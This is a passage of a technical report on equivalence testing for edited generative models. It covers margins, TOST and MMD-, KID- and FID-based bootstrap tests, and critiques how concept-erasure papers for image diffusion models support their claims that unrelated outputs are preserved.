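An evaluator can calibrate such a score against changes known to be harmful. One way is to damage the original model by degrees, for example with increasingly crude compression, and have people compare its images with the undamaged model's. The margin should be well below the score change at which people start to object to the damage. Similar reasoning applies in drug trials that compare a new drug with an established one because a placebo would be unethical. If the aim is to show that the new drug works at all, the margin has to be smaller than the established drug's advantage over a placebo.

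*Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) shows why it is useful to include a known difference in an equivalence test. It compares the loss, a measure of prediction error, of language models that differ in how they route each word through parts of the network. Five of ten pairs are equivalent with a margin of 0.02, and all ten are with a margin of 0.03 or 0.05. A different kind of router serves as a control that should not count as equivalent. Its loss is lower by 0.033, with a 90% interval of 0.025 to 0.041, so it would also pass as equivalent with the 0.05 margin.

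A deliberate change also tests whether the measurement can detect a difference. The EMA calls this ability assay sensitivity and points out that an insensitive trial makes treatments look more alike than they are. If an automatic grader marks every answer as acceptable, the measured difference is zero with a tiny standard error, and TOST would still conclude equivalence.

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) used an equivalence test to support a null result on whether language models can tell when someone has altered their internal computations. The models' reports were no better than chance, and the test put any advantage over chance below 0.15 percentage points of AUROC, a measure of how well the reports separated altered runs from unaltered ones. A model trained to report such alterations scored nearly perfectly under the same procedure, so the procedure could have detected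 the ability in the other models if they had it.

Many margins come instead from the spread of the scores. A common rule of thumb sets the margin at half a standard deviation, which would have allowed 0.44 points in the audio study that chose 0.25. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses 3 points on a 100-point scale, partly because this is about 0.2 standard deviations and partly because human annotators typically disagree by more. Spread is a weak basis for a margin because it measures how much individual scores vary, not how much a shift in the average matters. It would also allow a wider margin when ratings are less careful.

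If none of these methods gives a defensible margin, the evaluator can report the smallest margin that the data support. This is the distance from zero to the farther end of the 90% interval, which is 2.3 points for the 500 prompts. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) sets a margin of 5 points in advance and also reports the smallest margin its data support. Its results show equivalence to Claude Opus 4.6 only within 7 points, so the study claims "near-parity" instead of a match. Each score comes from a single run, so the 7-point margin doesn't account for variation between runs.

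Koobs and Koning (2026) argue in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* that such a bound should replace the test. Passing an equivalence test with a 5-point margin is useful only to someone whose decision depends on whether the change is below 5 points. A statement that the change is below 2.3 points, with 95% confidence, lets every reader work out the worst loss they would plausibly face.

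### Objections to equivalence testing

Margins can look arbitrary, and often no natural line separates negligible changes from important ones. Koobs and Koning argue that deferring to experts doesn't help in such cases, because "no expert or convention can make one appear". But a developer who calls a change of 0.5 FID "near-identical" has also used a margin without stating it. Stating the margin at least lets critics dispute it. For example, two trials of the blood thinner ximelagatran met their declared margin of 2 percentage points for strokes and related events, but advisers to the FDA judged the margin too generous. The agency refused approval, partly for that reason and partly over possible liver damage.

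Choosing the margin after seeing the data is a more serious problem. Campbell and Gustafson describe the extreme case, in which a researcher always picks the smallest margin that makes the test pass. Every experiment then demonstrates equivalence, and the test no longer limits the rate of false equivalence claims to 5%.

European regulators said in 2001 that researchers may narrow their equivalence limits after seeing the results, but not widen them. Researchers who set limits of 80% and 125% may claim the narrower range if they find a confidence interval of 90% to 115%, but they may not widen the limits to fit an interval of 75% to 120%. A margin chosen late can still be acceptable if it doesn't depend on the data. The maker of the inhaled insulin Afrezza hadn't declared a margin, but the FDA accepted non-inferiority because the result met the agency's usual margin for insulins.

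Declaring a margin in advance does not solve the problem either, because a developer can declare a very wide one. This is another reason to publish the whole interval. Reporting the smallest margin that the data support avoids the flaw that Campbell and Gustafson describe, provided that nobody then calls that margin negligible merely because the data support it. Showing that a difference is within 2.3 points does not establish that 2.3 points is small.

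The guarantee requires fixing the confidence level beforehand. Koobs and Koning remove that restriction with e-values, measures of evidence against a hypothesis that average at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. A true hypothesis therefore produces an e-value of 20 or more at most 5% of the time. They compute an e-value against every possible margin, and readers can afterwards choose a margin and its corresponding confidence level from the resulting curve. At any one confidence level, the margin is usually wider than if that level had been fixed beforehand.

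Equivalence tests also need large samples, and equally good models often fail them. In one of Schuirmann's examples, an imprecise study of two identical products had less than a 25% chance of passing. Some tests are more powerful only because they can declare equivalence when the data are too imprecise to support it. One that he examined uses the difference between the two one-sided p-values as its p-value, instead of the larger of the two. If the one-sided p-values are 0.44 and 0.40, neither is close to significant, yet the combined p-value is 0.04. It is better to accept an inconclusive result and collect more data if the claim matters.

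A Bayesian analysis expresses this uncertainty as a probability. The evaluator starts with a prior, a distribution of plausible changes before seeing the data, then updates it with the data and calculates the probability that the change lies within the margin. With a flat prior, the 500 prompts give a 53% probability that refusals changed by less than 1 point. This result is easier to understand than a failed test, but no more encouraging. A prior that favoured small changes would raise the probability, but to justify it the evaluator would need evidence that edits of this kind rarely do harm. Bayesian and standard equivalence tests both require a margin, and in simulations that Fitzgerald cites they reach fairly similar conclusions, though the Bayesian tests can have more power.

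Small losses can add up over successive updates. Ten updates might each raise the refusal rate on harmless requests by half a percentage point. A large enough test would correctly show that each version is equivalent to the previous one within a margin of 1 point, but over the ten updates the refusal rate would double from 5% to 10%. Developers can prevent this by keeping the original model and testing every new version against it, with one margin for the total change.

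## Equivalence tests for whole output distributions

The equivalence tests described so far apply to a single number, such as a refusal rate. An edit to a model can leave an average unchanged and still alter the model's output, for example by making its pictures less varied. To show that the whole distribution of outputs is nearly unchanged, an evaluator needs a distance between distributions and a margin for that distance.

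Liu and Gandy (2026), in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*, use MMD as the distance. If P is the original model's output distribution and Q is the edited model's, their hypotheses are

null: MMD(P, Q) ≥ θ
alternative: MMD(P, Q) < θ

where θ is the equivalence margin. Rejecting the null supports a claim of equivalence. MMD is never negative, so this takes one one-sided test instead of the two in TOST. KID is a squared MMD, so a margin of θ on MMD is a margin of θ² on KID.

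Most earlier equivalence tests covered less than a whole distribution. Dette and Kokot (2020), in *Efficient tests for bio-equivalence in functional data*, compare two groups of curves, such as measurements recorded over time. They claim equivalence if the largest gap between the two average curves is small enough, so a close match over most of the curve can't make up for a poor match elsewhere. They have a similar test for variances, but two groups could pass both tests and still differ in skewness.

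*Testing semiparametric model-equivalence hypotheses based on the characteristic function* (Chen, Meintanis and Zhu, 2021) compares whole distributions, using a distance that Liu and Gandy point out is in effect an MMD. The test requires samples of equal size. Liu and Gandy generalize it to unequal sizes and add a second, more cautious test.

### The normal approximation

In the first test, the evaluator estimates the squared MMD and its standard error from the two sets of images, and claims equivalence if

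estimated squared MMD + 1.645 × standard error < θ²

If the true MMD equals the margin θ, the rate of false claims approaches 5% as the number of images grows. But the test treats the estimate as normally distributed, and that approximation is poor when the two distributions are close, as it is for KID. When the margin is small, the approximation is therefore poor in borderline cases.

Chen, Meintanis and Zhu measured the rate of false equivalence claims in simulations. In one, each observation had six features, and the two distributions' means differed by 2 on every feature. They set the margin to the distance that this difference produces, so every claim of equivalence was false. With a Gaussian kernel and 2,000 trials, the error rate was 10.35% with 100 observations per sample, 7.25% with 200 and 5.85% with 300. With two features instead of six, it was 5.25% with 100 observations.

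Liu and Gandy varied the margin instead. They drew 200 observations from a normal distribution and set margins that corresponded to differences in means of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6. This experiment used a related distance that requires a formula for one of the distributions. The normal test made too many false claims near the margin, especially when the margin was small. The MMD version also made too many false claims when one set of handwritten digits contained only 1s and the other also contained some 3s. Liu and Gandy ran each experiment 100 times, so an error rate of 5% would have a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

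An example with one feature and the kernel x·y shows part of the cause. MMD is then the absolute difference between the two means, and the standard error of squared MMD is roughly twice the measured difference times the standard error of that difference. If the measured difference is too small by chance, the estimated standard error of squared MMD is too small as well, so an unusually low result also looks unusually precise.

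### A bound from the triangle inequality

Liu and Gandy's second test avoids the normal approximation. Write Pₘ for the original model's m images and Qₙ for the edited model's n images. MMD obeys the triangle inequality, so

MMD(P, Q) ≤ MMD(P, Pₘ) + MMD(Pₘ, Qₙ) + MMD(Qₙ, Q)

The middle term is the measured distance, computed with the plug-in formula. The other two are sampling errors, the distances between each finite set and the distribution it came from. Let η be the value that the sum of these two errors exceeds only 5% of the time. The true MMD is then at most the measured MMD plus η in at least 95% of experiments, and the evaluator can claim equivalence if

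measured MMD + η < θ

The sampling errors are unknown because P and Q are unknown, but a bootstrap can estimate η:

1. Draw m images with replacement from the original model's set, and compute the MMD between this resample and the full set.
2. Do the same with n images from the edited model's set.
3. Add the two distances.
4. Repeat this many times and take the 95th percentile of the sums.

Repeated images are not a problem for this bootstrap, although they distort a bootstrap of the unbiased KID estimate. This bootstrap only has to reproduce the plug-in distance between a finite set and its source, and that distance already includes each image's similarity to itself.

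If η were exact, the rate of false equivalence claims would be at most 5% at any sample size. But the test has lower power, because the inequality allows for both sampling errors hiding part of the true difference, which usually doesn't happen.

The one-feature example shows roughly how much power is lost. Suppose the feature has a standard deviation of 1 in both models and the evaluator generates 200 images from each. The table gives the probability of claiming equivalence with each test, first when the means differ by exactly the margin and then when the models are identical.

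| Margin | Normal test, at the margin | Normal test, identical models | Bootstrap test, at the margin | Bootstrap test, identical models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14% | 22% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 14% | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 11% | 92% | 1.3% | 55% |
| 0.6 | 8% | 100% | 1.3% | 100% |

Here η is 0.224, so the bootstrap test can never pass with a margin smaller than that. At a margin of 0.3, a test with an error rate of exactly 5% would pass identical models 82% of the time. The bootstrap test passes them 55% of the time, and the normal test passes them 92% of the time, but only because it produces more than twice as many false claims as it should. With about 290 images per model instead of 200, the bootstrap test would pass identical models 82% of the time. Generating more images usually takes little compute, so the bootstrap test is the better choice for a preservation claim.

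Another option is to change the estimator. *A Martingale Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Chatterjee and Ramdas, 2025) compares each pair of observations only with earlier pairs and averages the results. The resulting estimate is approximately normal for large samples, both when the distributions are identical and when they differ by a fixed amount. The paper uses it only to detect differences. An equivalence test would also need the approximation to hold between those cases, when the difference is about as large as the noise.

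### Choosing the margin from the test's power

Liu and Gandy also propose a way to choose θ. The evaluator picks a power, say 80%, and a true distance θ′ at which the test should have it, and sets

θ = θ′ + η₀.₉₅ + η₀.₈₀

where the last two terms are the 95th and 80th percentiles of the summed sampling errors. In their experiments θ′ is 0, so the test should pass identical models at least 80% of the time. The MMD version passed them nearly every time, because the triangle inequality makes the chosen margin wider than necessary.

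This margin is open to objection because it depends on the number of images and not on what users would notice. In the one-feature example, the formula gives a margin of 0.77 standard deviations with 50 images per model and 0.039 with 20,000. A developer who generates fewer images gets a wider margin, while identical models are equally likely to pass at either sample size. With θ′ = 0, the margin shrinks towards zero as the number of images grows, so any edited model that differs at all from the original will eventually fail, and the procedure effectively becomes a test of exact identity.

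The margin doesn't depend on the measured distance between the models, because the bootstrap resamples each set of images separately. A developer therefore can't use the bootstrap to fit the margin to a disappointing result, although the margin does widen when the edited model's outputs are more varied. A shared protocol could fix the number of images to make different developers' margins more comparable.

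The formula is most useful for planning. An evaluator can choose a margin that matters to users, then plan to use enough images to bring the formula's margin below it. Liu and Gandy say that their margin needs a more intuitive interpretation, and Dette and Kokot recommend setting margins with experts in the field.

### The cost of ruling out every difference

Theoretical computer scientists often use a stricter distance than MMD. It sums the absolute differences between two distributions' probabilities over all k possible outcomes, and ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 2 for distributions with no outcome in common.

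It takes about √k samples to test whether their source exactly matches a known distribution over k outcomes or is at least a fixed distance from it. The intuition comes from the birthday problem. If all k outcomes are equally likely, the first repeats appear after about √k samples, and a distribution spread evenly over only half the outcomes produces repeats twice as often.

An edited model is almost never identical to the original, so the evaluator needs a test that passes any model within a small distance ε₁ of the original and fails any model at least ε₂ away. If ε₁ is half of ε₂, the number of samples needed rises to about k/log k, where k is the number of possible outputs. Many tiny differences in probability can add up to either a small total or a large one, and telling these cases apart takes nearly as much data as learning the individual probabilities.

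Canonne, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing*, worked out the cost between these extremes. When both distributions are known only through samples, as with a model before and after an edit, the number needed is roughly

max(√k/ε₂², k^(2/3)/ε₂^(4/3)) + (k/log k) × max(ε₁/ε₂², (ε₁/ε₂²)²)

up to constants and a logarithmic factor. For a million outcomes, √k is 1,000, k^(2/3) is 10,000 and k/log k is about 72,000. Chakraborty, Fischer and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Gap between Tolerant and Non-tolerant Distribution Testing*, prove that for properties that don't depend on how the outcomes are labelled, such as uniformity, allowing for small differences at most squares the number of samples, ignoring logarithmic factors. The jump from √k to k/log k is close to that limit.

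A million outcomes is very few for a generative model. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values with 256 levels each, so there are 256³⁰⁷² possible images. In the worst case, no feasible sample could show that two image models are close in this strict sense. Closeness in this sense is also the wrong standard, because changing every pixel by one level can raise the distance to its maximum of 2 without any visible effect.

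MMD with a fixed kernel avoids this worst case because its sampling error depends on the kernel, not on the number of possible outcomes. If every image has a similarity of 1 to itself, as with a Gaussian kernel, the squared MMD between n images and the distribution they came from averages at most 1/n. With 10,000 images, the typical error in the MMD itself is therefore at most 0.01.

In exchange, some large differences have a small MMD. Suppose the kernel gives identical outcomes a similarity of 1 and different outcomes a similarity of 0. The original model produces k = 1,000,000 outcomes equally often, and the edited model produces only half of them, also equally often. The strict distance between the models is 1, but their MMD is 1/√k, or 0.001. The edited model would therefore pass an equivalence test with a margin of 0.01, despite having lost half of its possible outputs.

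A smoother kernel would reveal this loss if the missing outputs had something in common, but rare failures would still be hard to detect. If an edit replaces a share ε of a model's outputs, the MMD is ε times the MMD between the usual outputs and the replacements, so KID is multiplied by ε². The worst bedroom generator that Bińkowski and colleagues tested had a KID of 0.370 against real photographs. Replacing 1% of the photographs with that generator's images would produce a KID of only 0.000037. An evaluator should count rare but serious failures directly.

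MMD also has weaknesses when the aim is to detect a difference. *Non-asymptotic two-sample kernel testing with the spectrally truncated normalized MMD* (2026) cites proofs that MMD tests fall short of the best possible worst-case performance. Ribero, Schrab and Gretton (2026) found no test that was consistently the best in their experiments for *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests*. They consider MMD suitable for smooth differences but warn that it can miss subtle or localized ones.

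Ribero and colleagues propose a relative test for models trained to forget some of their data. It measures whether the model is closer to a copy retrained without that data or to the original model. They argue that even successful forgetting can leave harmless differences from the retrained copy. A relative test can't support a preservation claim, though, because a model can be closer to one model than to another without being close to either.

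### A procedure for KID

An evaluator can combine Liu and Gandy's bootstrap test with KID's kernel to test an edited image model. Published work supports only parts of this proposed procedure.

1. Choose prompts that represent the intended use and divide them at random into two halves. Generate one image per prompt, using the original model for one half and the edited model for the other. The separate prompts keep the two sets independent, as the published theory requires.
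2. Before scoring the edited model, calibrate the margin on deliberately damaged images. Use several types of damage, such as blur and reduced variety, and set the margin well below the lowest KID at which people object.
3. Compute the plug-in MMD between the two sets and estimate η with the bootstrap. The triangle inequality also gives a lower limit, so the interval for the true MMD runs from the measured value minus η (or 0, if that is negative) to the measured value plus η. Square both ends to get the interval for KID.
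4. Claim equivalence if the whole interval is below the margin. If the whole interval is above it, the change is larger than the margin. Otherwise the result is inconclusive.
5. Run two controls. A second set of images from the original model should usually pass, and a set with damage just beyond the margin should almost always fail.

Suppose people start to object when KID reaches 0.008, and the developer wants to allow at most half of that damage. For many kinds of damage, including replacing a share of the images, halving the damage halves MMD and divides KID by four, so the margin on KID is 0.002. If the measured MMD is 0.020 and η is 0.015, the interval is 0.005 to 0.035 for MMD and about 0.00003 to 0.0012 for KID, so the edited model passes.

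Chen, Meintanis and Zhu set their margins from known differences, which is a precedent for step 2, but they did so only in simulations and without human judgements. Their results also show why the distance measure must still be increasing with the difference between distributions at the margin. With six features, 300 observations per sample and a margin set at a difference of 2 in every mean, they tested distributions whose means differed by 1.8. They correctly concluded equivalence in only 8.55% of trials with the Gaussian kernel, compared with 99.2% with a kernel that falls off more slowly with distance. The Gaussian kernel assigns almost no similarity to samples that far apart, so a slightly smaller difference hardly changes the MMD.

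Steps 3 and 4 follow Liu and Gandy, except for the lower limit. Their theory assumes a characteristic kernel, which KID's cubic kernel is not, but the argument for the error rate doesn't depend on that property. It does require bounded similarities, and KID's are bounded because pixel values and features are. The 5% error rate should therefore hold for KID too.

An equivalence test based on KID compares only moments up to the third order, so feature distributions that differ only in higher moments can pass. To compare the whole distributions, an evaluator can use a characteristic kernel, such as the fixed-width Gaussian kernel in CMMD, and calibrate a new margin for it.

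### A procedure for FID

The square root of FID also obeys the triangle inequality, so the same kind of bound is possible, but FID's sampling error makes the bound too loose to be useful. For well-trained ImageNet generators, the plug-in error averaged about 3.6 with 10,000 images. If a set of that size has an FID of about 3.6 from its own distribution, two sets from the same unchanged model will have an FID of about 7.2. The upper limit on the FID between the two distributions is then roughly (√7.2 + 2√3.6)², or 42, although the true value is zero. Even with 50,000 images per set, the upper limit would be about 7.

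It is better to correct the bias first and measure the remaining noise by repetition:

1. Generate five batches of 50,000 images from each model, with new prompts and seeds for every batch, and match each original batch with an edited one.
2. For each of the five matches, compute the FID between the two batches at several sample sizes, shrinking both batches together. Extrapolate to unlimited images.
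3. Average the five corrected scores. The upper limit is this average plus 2.13 times their standard deviation divided by √5. (The multiplier allows for having only five scores.)
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 with five more batches from the original model in place of the edited ones. The average should be close to zero. If it is off by more than a small fraction of the margin, the correction isn't accurate enough and the batches need to be larger.
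5. Claim equivalence if the upper limit from step 3 is below the margin, which the evaluator calibrates on damaged images as for KID, but using corrected FID.

This procedure has less published support than the one for KID. Chong and Forsyth tested the extrapolation in step 2 with a fixed reference set, not with two sets that shrink together. The interval in step 3 and the decision rule are also new. The interval treats the corrected scores as roughly normal, but like KID's estimates, they may not be when the models are nearly identical. The evaluator should therefore also check that a set with damage just beyond the margin fails the test.

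With an outside reference set, the evaluator can instead apply TOST to the difference between the two models' corrected FIDs, using the standard error from the paired bootstrap. This needs fewer images, but it shows only that the models are about equally far from the reference.

The direct FID comparison requires 750,000 images, including the control in step 4. The KID procedure gives an upper limit with any number of images, and the limit tightens as images are added. If a developer can choose the score, KID needs fewer images to test and its error rate has stronger theoretical support. Both procedures test one edited copy of a model, not the editing method.

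## What published claims about edited image models show

The direct FID comparison proposed in the previous section needs 750,000 images, but the concept-removal studies discussed here use between 480 and 10,000 images per model.

*SPEED* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) removes concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4 by solving directly for new weights, which takes about five seconds for 100 celebrities. To check whether unrelated content is preserved, it computes FID between the images that the original and edited models generate from the first 1,000 COCO captions. *TRCE* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) removes sexual content from the same model and compares 3,000 images from the edited model with 30,000 from the original. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure*, published in October 2026, uses 5,000 captions and CMMD instead of FID.

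All three use the original model's output as the reference, but none of them gives an interval for its main preservation scores or declares an equivalence margin. (The October method does have a "margin", but it is a training setting that controls how far the edit moves a concept.)

Most claims in these papers compare one removal method with others, which requires confidence intervals but no margin for acceptable degradation. SPEED's introduction makes the stronger claim of erasure "without affecting non-target concepts". A lower FID than four competitors can't establish that, because the best of five methods may still do noticeable damage.

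### How would the unedited model score?

TRCE's edited model has an FID of 12.08, but some of that would be there without any edit. The results table has only a dash for the unedited model, but because FID is biased, 3,000 of that model's images would score above 0 against a set of 30,000. For the ImageNet generators discussed earlier, the bias averaged 3.6 with 10,000 images. If the bias shrinks as 1/n, it would be about 12 with 3,000 images, as large as TRCE's whole score.

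That estimate comes from different models and pictures, but TRCE's own experiments suggest the same thing. Chen and colleagues tried building the first stage of the edit from a single prompt template instead of the usual 15. The weaker edit let adversarial prompts succeed 51% of the time, compared with 10% for the usual version, but its FID was only slightly lower, at 10.57.

The missing baseline also distorts comparisons between methods. MACE, an older method, scores 17.44 in the same table, which looks about 1.4 times as bad as TRCE. If the unedited model would score 10, MACE has added 7.4 points and TRCE 2.1, so MACE's increase is about 3.6 times as large. Generating another 3,000 images from the original model, with new seeds, would supply the baseline.

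### One edit measured with 480 and 10,000 captions

*Differential Vector Erasure* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) scores the same edits at two sample sizes, which is rare. Its method, DVE, intervenes while the image generator FLUX.1-dev generates an image, without changing the model's weights. At each step, the model predicts a direction in which to move the unfinished image. DVE calculates how that direction differs between the unwanted concept and a harmless substitute, such as "nudity" and "dressed". If the user's prompt moves the image towards the unwanted concept, DVE pushes it back.

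The team measured FID against 30,000 COCO photographs. For nudity they used 10,000 captions in the main results, but only 480 for objects and artistic styles. To defend the smaller number, they scored three of their edits, and the same three made by a rival method, EraseAnything, at both sizes. This report adds the changes from the unedited model.

| Model | FID, 480 captions | Change | FID, 10,000 captions | Change |
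|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 115.27 | | 21.32 | |
| DVE, nudity removed | 108.99 | −6.28 | 21.70 | +0.38 |
| DVE, church removed | 112.60 | −2.67 | 22.17 | +0.85 |
| DVE, Van Gogh removed | 114.10 | −1.17 | 22.39 | +1.07 |
| EraseAnything, nudity removed | 117.08 | +1.81 | 21.75 | +0.43 |
| EraseAnything, church removed | 114.41 | −0.86 | 23.86 | +2.54 |
| EraseAnything, Van Gogh removed | 117.97 | +2.70 | 23.41 | +2.09 |

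All three DVE edits appear to improve the model in an evaluation with 480 captions, but to make it worse in one with 10,000. The result for EraseAnything's removal of churches reverses in the same way.

The unedited model's score falls by 94 points between the two columns, so at least four fifths of the 480-caption score was probably bias. The number of generated images grew, while the set of real photographs, by Zhang and colleagues' description, stayed at 30,000. They nevertheless say that FID falls as "more real samples" are used.

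The population difference between two models is the same in both columns, so subtracting one column's change from the other's removes it. This gives −6.28 − 0.38 = −6.66 for nudity, −3.52 for church and −2.24 for Van Gogh. If the set-up was the same at both sizes, these numbers contain only bias differences and random error.

Bias alone could produce these score differences. A 7% difference between the bias of the unedited model and that of the nudity edit would be enough to produce the largest one. Noise might also be enough. If the 3.6% scatter that *M3-Score* found for FID applied here, each 480-caption score would have a standard deviation of about 4 points, and the difference between two independent scores would have a standard deviation of about 6. Using the same captions and seeds for both models would reduce the latter by an unknown amount.

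The agreement among the three DVE edits is weaker evidence than it looks, because all three are compared with the same score for the unedited model, 115.27. If that score came from an unusually poor batch, every edit would seem to be an improvement. The same applies to a larger experiment in the paper, where a language model chose the harmless substitutes for 12 objects. All 12 edited models scored below 115.27, with an average of 112.55. Zhang and colleagues argue that averaging over 12 concepts reduces small-sample variance. Averaging does reduce the noise in the edited models' results, but it does not reduce the bias or the error in the single score they are all compared with.

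They give no error bars, partly because of the computation required and partly because they fix the random seed, which they say "ensures the reliability" of the experiments. A fixed seed makes a result repeatable on the same captions, but it does not show what the result would have been on another 480 captions.

Splitting the 10,000 images already generated for each model into 20 blocks of 480, with the same captions in each block for both models, could separate bias from noise. The spread of the 20 differences in FID would measure the noise at that sample size. If the differences averaged about −6 for the nudity edit, bias would explain most of the reversal. If they averaged about +0.4, the published −6.28 would be mostly due to chance in the choice of captions.

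Zhang and colleagues took the unedited model's score of 21.32 in the 10,000-caption column from the EraseAnything paper, so the changes in that column may partly reflect differences in software or settings. The rough method used earlier for Janus-Pro gives a standard error of about 0.27 for the difference between two such scores. The rises of 0.85 and 1.07 are well beyond that and the rise of 0.38 is not, but the standard error doesn't account for differences in set-up. The table is good evidence against trusting the 480-caption improvements, but weaker evidence that DVE damaged the model.

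Zhang and colleagues reply that the sample size doesn't affect their conclusions about methods, since DVE has a lower FID than EraseAnything in every comparison at both sizes. The FID results in the table do favor DVE, but a preservation claim compares an edited model with its original, and that comparison reverses between the two sizes. DVE's lead over EraseAnything is also unstable, shrinking from 8.09 points to 0.05 for nudity. EraseAnything's score in the 0.05-point comparison also comes from the earlier paper.

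They also argue that general FID need not be measured for every removed concept because it usually varies little between concepts. But in their own table, EraseAnything's FID on 10,000 captions ranges from 21.75 to 23.86 depending on the concept removed. An evaluator who tested only the removal of nudity would report a rise of 0.43 and miss the rise of 2.54 after removing churches.

### Real photographs or the original model's images?

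Premise 5 could fail even if an edit left FID against real photographs exactly unchanged, because of the two-towns problem from the first section.

In a further DVE experiment, on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the unedited model had an FID of 22.94 with 10,000 captions. Three settings of the edit gave 21.14, 21.03 and 19.66, and the lowest score came from the setting that removed the most nudity. That setting also had the lowest CLIP score, which measures how well images match their captions and fell from 31.85 to 31.30. If these differences are real, the edit did not preserve the model's ordinary output. The pictures would be closer to COCO photographs, which users might welcome, but would follow their captions slightly less well.

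Some evaluations build this ambiguity into the score. Fuchi and Takagi (2025), in *Erasing with Precision*, tested 11 removal methods on 18 concepts with a benchmark called EraseEval. One of its preservation scores is

1 − (CMMD of edited model − CMMD of original) / CMMD of original

with results below 0 raised to 0 and results above 1 lowered to 1. An edited model whose CMMD falls by half therefore gets the same perfect score as one that hasn't changed. This makes sense for a claim of no degradation, but it can't support a claim that behaviour stayed the same.

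Nine of the 11 methods averaged at least 0.945 on this score in every category of concept. Of the other two, one scored about 0.8 and the other 0. Fuchi and Takagi conclude that such scores hardly distinguish the methods. Most of the methods may preserve ordinary images, or the score may fall only when the damage is severe.

MACE's results give some reason to suspect the second explanation. It scored between 0.974 and 1 on EraseEval. In SPEED's comparison of five methods for removing the cartoon dog Snoopy, MACE had the highest FID between the original and edited models' COCO images, at 42.62. MACE was also furthest from the original in TRCE's comparison of methods for removing sexual content. The removed concepts and distance measures differ, so these results don't cleanly test the effect of the reference set. That would require scoring the same images against both references.

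The original model's output is the better reference for a preservation claim, because a score of zero then means that the edited model's output matches the original's. However, the score also gets worse when the edit improves the output, for example if the original draws hands badly and the edited model draws them well. An evaluator who also wants to know whether quality changed needs a separate comparison with real photographs or with people's preferences.

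### Damage to related concepts

COCO captions describe everyday scenes, such as kitchens, buses and dogs. Removing Van Gogh's style from an image model is more likely to disturb its imitations of Monet than its pictures of buses, but Monet's style has almost no weight in an average over COCO captions.

Li and colleagues measured both kinds of damage in SPEED. After removing Van Gogh with five different methods, they generated 300 images in the style of each of four other painters and computed FID against the original model's images. These are the results for three of the methods, where ConAbl and UCE are older methods:

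| Images scored | ConAbl | UCE | SPEED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday COCO captions | 18.36 | 19.63 | 20.36 |
| Picasso | 77.01 | 43.02 | 35.86 |
| Monet | 63.80 | 40.49 | 16.85 |
| Gauguin | 63.20 | 32.62 | 24.94 |
| Caravaggio | 79.25 | 61.72 | 39.75 |

ConAbl has the best COCO score of the five methods but the worst score for each of the four painters. An evaluator who used only COCO would choose the method that did the most damage to related styles. ConAbl's CLIP score on the everyday captions also fell only slightly, from 26.53 to 26.46.

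The rows can't be compared because the painters' scores come from 300 images each and the COCO scores from 1,000. Sample sizes match within each row, and differences in bias are unlikely to explain the gaps of 38 to 47 points between ConAbl and SPEED for the painters. The 2-point gap on COCO is much weaker evidence of a real difference.

DVE's results for objects show a similar split between FID and recognition of the objects that were not removed. Zhang and colleagues removed objects in groups of three and checked whether a classifier still recognised the other nine objects in their test. Averaged over 12 groups, recognition of those other objects fell from 88.3% to 71.7%. Over the same edits, FID on 480 COCO captions improved from 115.27 to 106.94, the best score of any method in the comparison. In the worst group, which removed cassette players, chain saws and French horns, recognition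 of the remaining objects fell from 92% to 61%.

Removing an object from a model can also damage concepts that seem unrelated to it. After DVE removed the English springer, a breed of dog, the classifier recognised 13 of 20 bananas instead of all 20, although FID on COCO was 114.70, slightly better than the original model's. The banana result was the largest drop among 132 pairs of removed and tested objects, so chance probably exaggerates it, but it is a reason to test some concepts that seem unrelated to the edit.

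Chen and colleagues also tested the removal of artists' styles, using 20 prompts per artist and GPT-4o to judge whether the images still showed the requested style. Removing Van Gogh with TRCE lowered accuracy on other artists' styles from 95% to 85%, while an older method, ESD, lowered it to 67%.

Li and colleagues used SPEED to remove 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion, and generated 500 images of 100 others. A face-recognition program correctly identified 89.66% of the images of the others before the edit and 85.54% afterwards. They describe this as "minimal appearance changes". If the images are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the loss runs from about 0 to 8 percentage points, so the data are compatible with anything from almost no loss to one in 12 celebrity images becoming unrecognisable. The paper doesn't set a limit on how large a loss still counts as minimal.

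Tests on ordinary captions miss losses concentrated in a few concepts, but they do detect heavy damage. When UCE removed the same 100 celebrities, recognition of the others fell to 20.92%, and the CLIP score on COCO fell from 26.53 to 13.49. In the October 2026 study, a method called STEREO, which strongly resists attempts to recover removed nudity, had a CMMD of 139.47 on COCO captions, compared with 1.43 for the study's own method.

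That study focuses its evaluation on related concepts. It observes that existing methods can preserve broad everyday concepts, but that preserving closely related ones, such as Will Smith when the target is Barack Obama, "remains unsolved". For celebrities and artistic styles, it computes CMMD on 50 related people or styles as well as on COCO. It also keeps those test concepts out of the editing process for every method, because a method could otherwise protect exactly those concepts and damage other related concepts. Kim and Qi likewise call for finer benchmarks that capture unintended distortion of related attributes.

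### Does FID agree with people?

Even with the right captions and reference, a small change in FID matters only if it corresponds to something people notice. The best-known large test of this is in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics and their unfair treatment of diffusion models* (Stein, Cresswell and colleagues, 2023). People judged the realism of images from many generators, and no existing metric correlated strongly with their judgements. In particular, FID did not reflect how realistic people found the images from diffusion models. Stein and colleagues traced part of the problem to the Inception network and recommended DINOv2 features instead.

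Jayasumana and colleagues, who proposed CMMD, compared a text-to-image model with a version of the same model that stopped refining its images early. People strongly preferred the fully refined images, which also scored better on CMMD, but the unfinished ones scored better on FID. This is closer to a before-and-after comparison than to a comparison of unrelated generators, though it covers only one pair. Both EraseEval and the October 2026 study chose CMMD partly because of this work, but neither checked whether CMMD matches people's judgements of concept removal.

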